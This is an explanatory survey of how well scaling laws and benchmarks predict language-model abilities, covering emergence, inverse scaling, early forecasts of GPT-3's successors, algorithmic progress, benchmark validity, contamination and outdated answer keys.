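A model's performance on one task is harder to predict than its overall loss, just as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than the weather over a whole season. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one task makes up a tiny part of it. If one token in a million belonged to the answer to a three-digit sum, and a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0.1, the model would go from hopeless to very good at addition. Its overall loss would fall by only about 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a chart.

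In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

One of their examples is a test in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and only the largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, clearly beat chance. But Branwen reported that better prompts had raised GPT-3's score on the same test above 70 per cent. If so, a model a third of PaLM's size could already do the task, and the sudden change at PaLM's size was that an ordinary prompt became enough.

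### How the scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a more general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

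| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The average number of correct tokens rises by less than a quarter, while the score rises more than eightfold. A tester who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly learned something new.

The researchers tested several predictions of this explanation. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens it would take to correct each answer, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. When they used more questions, small models that had seemed to score zero were right more often than chance. Over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability.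 The researchers also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

The argument is convincing for many of the charts, but it leaves several things unexplained. An answer with two of its three digits right is useless to someone who needs the sum, so usefulness does jump even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

The multiplying of errors across digits also doesn't fully explain GPT-3's results on addition. If GPT-3 wrote three digits one at a time, with independent errors, its accuracy per digit would be under 22 per cent below 6 billion parameters, 43 per cent at 13 billion and 93 per cent at 175 billion. Accuracy per digit rises more gradually than accuracy on whole answers, but it still at least doubles by 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 also often read and wrote several digits as a single token, which leaves fewer steps for errors to multiply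 over.

Answers to multiple-choice questions are only one token long, so errors can't compound across tokens. Scoring only the model's top choice can still hide progress, because the score doesn't change until the right option overtakes the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Brier score, which changes gradually because it measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. On some tasks, including MMLU, even this score stayed at the level of guessing until the model's loss fell below a certain threshold, so the scoring rule doesn't explain every jump.

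### Can anyone predict a test score in advance?

Showing afterwards that a gentler score would have risen smoothly is much easier than forecasting a score. Researchers who try to forecast usually do it in two steps. They predict the model's loss on the correct answers to the test from its size and training data, and then convert this loss, L, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

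The value b is close to the score for guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve can reach, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them. The score changes sharply with loss near L₀ and hardly at all far from it. A forecast based only on models that still score near the guessing level therefore tends to fail, because their results do not show where the rise will begin.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1 per cent as much computation as training the larger ones. The predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but less accurate on others.

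Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a set called HumanEval. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which behaves more like loss than a plain percentage does. The prediction was good for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

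Multiple-choice tests are a further complication because scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer and colleagues described in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 and each of three wrong options 0.1. It answers correctly. If a larger model gives the right option 0.4 but one wrong option 0.45, it answers incorrectly even though its loss on the right answer is lower. Predicting scores therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong options will change, which ordinary scaling laws don't cover.

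The most useful overall check is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), in which Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. Some tests are predictable, as the examples above show, but a forecaster can't assume that a new test will be one of them.

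### When larger models did worse

In 2022, researchers set up the Inverse Scaling Prize to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. It offered $250,000 in total, including a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants each submitted at least 300 test questions, and the organisers tested several families of models on them, including some that the entrants could not try themselves. Using several families made it less likely that a trend was limited to one company's models.

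*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports the results of a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each, and no first or second prizes were awarded. One task told models to end a famous saying with a different word from the usual one. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to give the usual ending. Another task asked whether a bet had been a good decision. In the solved examples in the prompt, good bets always won and bad bets always lost, but the real questions included bad bets that won.

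Many of these trends soon reversed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, scores fell as models grew, then rose again as they grew further. Scores rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four. GPT-4 later answered every question about bets correctly.

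A simple calculation shows how such a reversal can happen. Take questions with two options in which the word "not" reverses the answer. Suppose that a model knows the answer to the plain question with probability s and notices the "not" with probability n. If it knows the answer but misses the "not", it picks the wrong option, and if it doesn't know the answer, it guesses:

accuracy = s × n + (1 − s)/2

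| Model (invented figures) | Knows the plain answer | Notices the "not" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 46% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 88% |

The medium model does worst because it has learned the facts but not yet the effect of the word. Someone who had tested only the small and medium models would have predicted even worse results for the large one. But PaLM kept getting worse on four tasks, so some trends like this may not reverse.

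Longer reasoning can also lower scores. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues added irrelevant numbers or program code to simple counting questions. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often the irrelevant material distracted them. Question difficulty can also affect the direction of a trend, as it did for error-incoherence.

### Two early forecasts

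Soon after GPT-3 appeared, two writers who knew the field well drew very different conclusions from the improvement over GPT-2.

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that simple networks become more intelligent when they are much larger and train on more varied data. For example, a small network can lower its loss by memorising common sums, but a vast body of text has too many sums to memorise, so a large network eventually does better by learning arithmetic. Branwen expected developers to scale up GPT-3 by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and predicted from the trend lines that models would solve many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. These included WinoGrande, a larger and harder set of Winograd schemas.

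The blogger nostalgebraist wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November. In it, nostalgebraist accepts that loss would keep falling and that a model with the lowest possible loss would have most human abilities, but argues that most of the abilities people cared about might depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, which no affordable model would reach. The blogger predicts that larger models would be useful but "banal". They would automate routine language work, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and their abstract reasoning would achieve little.

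The main evidence was that GPT-3, with solved examples in its prompt, did only about as well on many tests as a version of BERT about 500 times smaller that had been further trained on each task. nostalgebraist thought nobody knew whether GPT-3 was much more capable than prompting could show or the extra size had added very little. In a note added in November 2021, nostalgebraist withdrew this, because a paper published that March had described a way of tuning prompts automatically that made GPT models perform as well as BERTs of similar size. By then, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed every claim in the essay.

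Branwen's predictions about what later language models would do were far better. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande in 2023, up from 77.7 per cent for GPT-3, and people score about 94. Models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and produce groundbreaking mathematical results are certainly smart in ways that GPT-3 was not. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast of 10 trillion parameters. Branwen's clearest mistake was thinking it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Within a few years, the largest technology companies were competing to build bigger models.

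It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from size. Results in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 support Branwen's view. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the finished chat model 74.0 per cent. GPT-4's exam results therefore came almost entirely from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But OpenAI did not reveal how much improvements in data or algorithms contributed to that stage.

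*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from further training of the base models and the move to reasoning models. Neither of the earlier essays forecast this, though Branwen called GPT-3's design obsolete and expected better methods.

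Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent on average (a geometric mean). The improvement looks modest, and no one could have guessed from the figures alone that major mathematical results would begin at 47 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had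 predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

These figures have problems too. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of its own code, and its models have not all divided text into tokens the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurements may have caused the bend in the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

One of nostalgebraist's arguments has held up much better than the forecast. A larger model that scores higher with the same prompt may be better at the task, or it may be better at inferring which task the prompt's writer intended. The word-meaning test seems to be an example of this.

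### Do prompting techniques carry over to newer models?

Many published findings are advice about how to use a model, and that advice may not work on newer models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested this on 195 programming tasks with three pairs of older and newer models. It compared a plain request with four other prompts. The first added two solved examples, and the second told the model to think step by step. The third added step-by-step explanations, some right and some deliberately wrong, and the fourth asked the model to express its reasoning as code.

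The table gives the number of extra tasks that each model solved with each prompt, compared with the plain request, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong explanations | Reasoning as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
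| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that how much a prompting technique helps newer models, compared with older ones, depends on the model family. They suggest that newer GPT models need less help because they have learned to do without prompting what the prompts used to make them do. The results for solved examples fit this explanation, but adding right and wrong explanations to the prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more than it had helped GPT-3.5.

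The numbers are also too small to support detailed conclusions. If two prompts lead to different results on 20 tasks, the standard error of the gain is √20, or about 4.5 tasks, and the standard error of a change in gain between two models is about 6.3 tasks. The largest change in the table, 9.7 tasks for step-by-step prompts with Mistral, is about one and a half standard errors. Mistral Large is also about 17 times the size of Mistral 7B, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and age.

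With a plain request, GPT-4o solved on average only one more task than GPT-3.5. The gap may be surprisingly small because many of the functions depend on other parts of a project that the models could not see. All six models came out in 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Rudyk and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which o1-mini, a reasoning model, often did as well with simple instructions as with elaborate ones. This makes sense, since it had already been trained to write out its steps.

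### Do tools built for older models keep their advantage?

A similar question arises for software that researchers build around a model to make up for its weaknesses. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) examined four tools that use a language model to write tests for computer programs. The tools' developers had mostly evaluated them with GPT-3.5. HITS divides each piece of code into smaller parts and prompts the model to write tests for each part. CoverUp finds the lines that no test has reached and prompts the model to write more tests.

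Konstantinou and colleagues ran all four with GPT-4o-mini on six complete Java projects. They compared the four with a simple method that asked the model for tests and gave it up to five chances to correct errors. They measured line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, and planted small bugs to see how many the tests caught.

| Method | Line coverage | Planted bugs caught |
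|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| HITS | 42.4% | 28.0% |
| SymPrompt | 41.0% | 28.4% |
| CoverUp | 38.9% | 26.3% |
| TestSpark | 23.7% | 13.9% |

The simple method also had the best line coverage with two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. HITS covered fewer lines despite making about 40 per cent more requests to the models on average.

However, the totals combine very different results from the six projects. On three of them, at least one of the tools beat the simple method's line coverage. On one of these three, CoverUp reached 84 per cent and the simple method 50. On another project, the simple method reached 46 per cent and none of the tools got above 16, which lowered the tools' totals considerably. The models may also have seen half of the projects in training.

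The researchers did not run the same comparison with GPT-3.5, and they used complete projects, whereas earlier studies had tested selected classes (sections of a program). The tools may therefore have lost their advantage because the models improved, or they may never have had one on complete projects. Either way, a developer who chose one of these tools because of its original results would have had good reason to test it again.

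### When better algorithms matter more than size

Kaplan, whose 2020 measurements encouraged developers to build larger models, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

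Branwen's essay puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. The limit of 10^26 is about 320 times that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. If this had continued for the six years after GPT-3, better algorithms would have contributed a factor of 729 (3^6), which is more than the growth in computation. A LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes Anthropic as writing that many of its models had used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. One participant replied that the largest Claude models may have used more.

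Some progress doesn't appear in loss. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, can change what a model does without making it better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Anthropic evaluated the models with different settings, so small differences between scores may mean little, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to reconcile with a forecast based on loss alone, which would put GPT-4.5 ahead.

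The timing of progress also points to changes in training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the person who made the 2021 forecast traces the speed-up to OpenAI, and finds a similar doubling in Anthropic's progress only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that the same kind of training may have reached Anthropic later. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, without a matching speed-up in measures of ability.

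A forecast based on size alone therefore needs an assumption about algorithms, and nobody agrees on one. MIRI's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes training after the first stage, puts the annual gain at between 16 and 60 times instead of three. It measures how quickly cheaper models catch up with an existing level of ability, which may be easier than reaching a new one. The difference between the estimates is enormous even over two years:

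| Annual gain from algorithms | Equivalent increase in computation after two years |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times |
| 16 times | 256 times |
| 60 times | 3,600 times |

Computation still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One reason is that gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from more computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important inventions from small models one at a time to measure how much each had helped. Together, the inventions made the models less than ten times more efficient, while an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain much more of that gain at large scale, mainly by the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with computation.

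*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that helps more at larger scale. The method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, and a run with 100,000 times as much computation four times as efficient. A developer who tried it only on the small run would probably not think it worth keeping.

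## When does an old test stop measuring what it was built to measure?

A forecast of a future model's score is useful only if the test still measures the same ability in that model. A benchmark's questions can stay the same for years while models learn the answers, the facts behind the answers change, and developers build systems that handle the questions in new ways.

### What a score stands for

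Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is named for. Psychologists developed the concept for testing things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school arithmetic problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the answer key.

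GSM8K has been judged generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its designers explained what they wanted to measure, had people write new problems, and checked them. But the problems also require reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic, and a single score doesn't show which of these a model lacks. The designers kept no questions in reserve and did not analyse the models' errors. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can solve school word problems, but weaker evidence that it can reason logically in general.

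Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the papers had a widely accepted definition. Just 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

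About half of the papers (53.4 per cent) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The counts also depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

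### Using one test to check another

If two tests measure the same ability, their scores should be related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates this with two mathematics tests, MATH and the much harder FrontierMath. A model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other, which is called convergent validity. The two tests should also be more closely related to each other than to a geography quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If all three were equally related, the scores might reflect a model's general quality rather than anything specific to mathematics.

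Social scientists express this with a latent factor model, in which a few hidden abilities explain the scores on many tests:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is the list of its hidden abilities, and e is the error specific to each test, such as the effect of a confusing answer format. L is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each test depends on each ability.

In the simplest case, with one ability, standardised scores and independent errors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose MATH has a loading of 0.8 on mathematical ability, FrontierMath 0.7 and the geography quiz 0.1. The two mathematics tests would correlate at 0.56, and MATH and the quiz at 0.08.

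Language models differ from people in one important way. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a statistical program may discover "size" and present it as an ability. Kearns therefore adds the number of parameters, n, to the model:

f = w log n + r

The weights w show how much each ability grows with size, and r is everything that size does not explain. The method also converts scores to a scale on which size has an S-shaped effect.

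Kearns tried this on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which was related to model size and accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variation. The new model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor mostly reflected size. But a version with the S-shaped scale and no size term gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the change of scale probably explains most of the difference.

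The new method also predicted scores on tasks left out of the calculation, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new method is also hard to apply to the leading models, because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

Kearns hopes that combining many tests will average out the flaws of each, including contamination. That works only if the flaws are independent. If a developer's training data contained several mathematics tests, its models' scores on all of them would rise together, which would look like convergent validity. If nearly every model scores 97 per cent on MATH, by contrast, the test is saturated, and its scores vary too little to correlate closely with anything.

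### How testers detect leaked questions

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test questions or their answers. A developer can search the data for word sequences from the test, but this misses reworded copies, and outsiders rarely have access to the data.

Outsiders therefore look for signs in the model's output that it was trained on the test. One sign is that it assigns unusual probabilities to the test's words. According to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), recent evidence suggests that such signs reveal much less with datasets as large as those used in pretraining. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another method, in which testers hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Knowing the subject doesn't help much with the exact wording of a wrong answer, yet some commercial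 models supplied it with high accuracy. Later training can erase some of these signs.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found more direct evidence of leaked test questions in four base models from Chinese companies. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer.

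| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| 500 problems from MATH | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a misspelling in HumanEval, "examble", which is very hard to explain unless they had trained on the text. But a match doesn't always prove a leak. The sentences in WinoGrande come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model shown one can guess the other, and all four models "leaked" 13 to 14 per cent of that test. Finding no match doesn't prove the data was clean either, since a different prompt might produce one.

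To estimate how much leaks had raised the models' scores, Qin and colleagues counted every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This penalty is too harsh to estimate the leaks' effect, because ERNIE might have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2. These figures imply that it was right on about 92 per cent of the leaked questions and 86 per cent of the others. If it had not seen the others before, the leak added only about five points to its score.

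Qin and colleagues also found signs of leaks in models that carry out computer tasks. In Terminal-Bench, hidden tests check the model's work. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro referred to rules that existed only in those tests, while its predecessor did so on one. In one case, it listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece of choral music. This is weaker evidence of a leak than the misspelling, because choral ranges are fairly standard and the model might have guessed them.

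### Fresh, private and reworded tests

The most convincing check for contamination is a new test that matches the old one. Scale AI made one for GSM8K, called GSM1k, with 1,205 problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that people wrote the problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the problems to those in GSM8K by number of steps and size of answer.

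Readers could barely tell the two sets apart. When they saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder and may have been slightly easier.

Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. They may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the problems without having seen them. The researchers favoured the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

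Contamination inflated the affected models' scores, but these models had also learned to solve problems they had not seen. Phi-2 scored 6 per cent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

It is hard to keep a test private. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies' servers, so they kept a few extra problems in reserve in case the others leaked. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025. Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes until it is published, and then it can leak into training data like any other test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories and discussion forums, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data.

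Exams that change every year provide a regular supply of new questions. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses India's JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for engineering colleges. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 questions than on those from 2019 to 2024. The drop could be a sign of modest contamination, but it could also be due to chance or a harder exam. With only 190 new questions, the margin of error for a model with a true score of 80 per cent is almost six points.

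Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, and GSM-Symbolic did something similar by changing names and numbers. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested whether rewording removes the advantage a model gains from having seen a question. Singh made 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each. Only a private record determined which answer was right, so a model that had not seen the record could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the records for half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same tasks.

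| Form of the task | Range of gains from having seen the record (points) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2–10.7 | 6.3 |
| Reworded | 3.2–10.3 | 6.3 |
| Same logic, different data layout or program interface | 2.8–5.6 | 4.1 |

Rewording the questions removed almost none of the advantage of having seen them in training, and restructuring them removed about a third. A model that does as well on a reworded question as on the original may therefore still be relying on what it saw in training. The gains measured here are not a good estimate of the gains on real benchmarks, because these tasks could not be solved by reasoning. A strong model that could already solve a leaked problem would gain less from the leak.

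Changing what a question asks for is a stricter test. Qin and colleagues tested models on 89 programming tasks in their original form and with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5. These drops are large, but altered tasks can also be harder, and the study had no human comparison like the one for GSM1k.

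### Wrong and outdated answers

A test's answer key may have been wrong from the start. While making GSM1k, the researchers had a second person solve each problem without seeing the intended answer, and they discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of 2,108 problems passed. Some of the differences must have come from the second solver's mistakes, but the result shows how easy it is to write a faulty or ambiguous question, even in school arithmetic.

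Errors in a test's answer key matter most when scores are high. If 3 per cent of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97 per cent. A model that scores 99 per cent is probably repeating some of the key's mistakes, which would be a sign of contamination.

Other benchmark answers have become wrong over time. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in five factual benchmarks. It selected the questions whose answers change over time and compared their answer keys with Wikipedia and web search results from July 2025. The percentages below are shares of those time-sensitive questions, not of the whole benchmarks.

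| Benchmark | Released | Outdated key | GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and lost the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

The exact figures are doubtful. When people checked a sample, the search had found the right answer only about 90 per cent of the time. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would disagree with the answer key about half the time. A disagreement rate of 64 per cent therefore suggests a problem with the comparison. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini appears to have given the current answer to almost every outdated question, which is surprisingly good for a small model from 2024. Jiang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the current answers from web pages, so the two sets of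 answers may match partly because the same model produced both.

Testers can update the answer keys, but then new scores can't be compared with old ones. They can also put a date in the question, so that the right answer never changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) does this with 312 questions about German law. In one, a tenant sends an email on 20 February 2025 objecting to the end of a lease. The objection is valid because on 1 January the law had stopped requiring a signed letter. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful at the time, although a change in the law that August would have allowed it.

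Questions tied to a specific date test something slightly different, because a model must know both the old and new rules and work out which applies. Web search didn't reliably help, since models with search tended to favour newer law even for old cases. Like any other questions, these can also leak into training data.

### The age of the questions

Even when the answer keys are correct, a model's performance on old questions can be a poor predictor of its performance on new ones. Legal documents, scientific papers and news change over time, and a model may handle texts from 2015 better or worse than texts from 2025.

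In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, such as patents, court decisions and medical abstracts. They scored each model on each year's items, then tried to predict its score on the following year's items. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average error by about a third compared with using the average of all earlier years.

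Suppose one unchanged model scores 80, 77, 74, 71 and 68 per cent on questions from 2021 to 2025, and then 65 per cent on questions from 2026. The average of the earlier scores, 74, overestimates the 2026 score by nine points, while the 2025 score overestimates it by only three. Real scores change less regularly and do not always fall. Two GPT-5.6 models scored lower on later items in a test of predicting scientific citations, but higher on later questions about the news.

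In this study, the questions get newer while the model stays the same. The study therefore doesn't show whether a result for GPT-3 is evidence about GPT-6, or whether a newer model's score predicts its successor's well. The findings may also matter little for timeless questions, such as how many rolls fit on four trays.

The remedy is to record when each item was written and report scores by date. Thomas and colleagues found that methods that used dates also helped choose between models. With yearly data, these methods roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. But a single month or year may contain few questions, which makes the latest score less precise. With monthly data, using only the latest score improved the predictions but did not help pick the best model.

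### Old questions, new kinds of system

What a test measures also depends on the kind of model taking it. Researchers tested GPT-2 on Winograd schemas by comparing the probabilities it gave to two versions of each sentence. A chat model receives the same schema as a question, so its score also depends on whether it understands the instruction. A reasoning model can work through the sentence before it answers. Tools matter too. If a model can use a calculator, GSM8K mainly tests whether it can turn a word problem into arithmetic, and if it can search the web, a test of factual knowledge partly measures how well it searches.

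Settings that suited earlier models can disadvantage later ones. The software that Zhang and colleagues used for GSM8K stopped every answer after 256 tokens. Some models had not finished their chain of thought by then, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. Under the original limit, those models would have lost points for writing out their steps, even though doing so helped them.

How a tester accesses a model can affect its score. Developers usually run benchmarks through an API, a connection for computer programs, while most people use a chat website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande.

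Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the chat websites, and answers were more consistent from run to run. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The researchers could not be sure that the website and the API ran the same model, so the gap may partly reflect different versions. They tried to reproduce the websites' results by changing the API's settings and adding the hidden instructions that chat products are thought to use, but this did not reliably close the gap.

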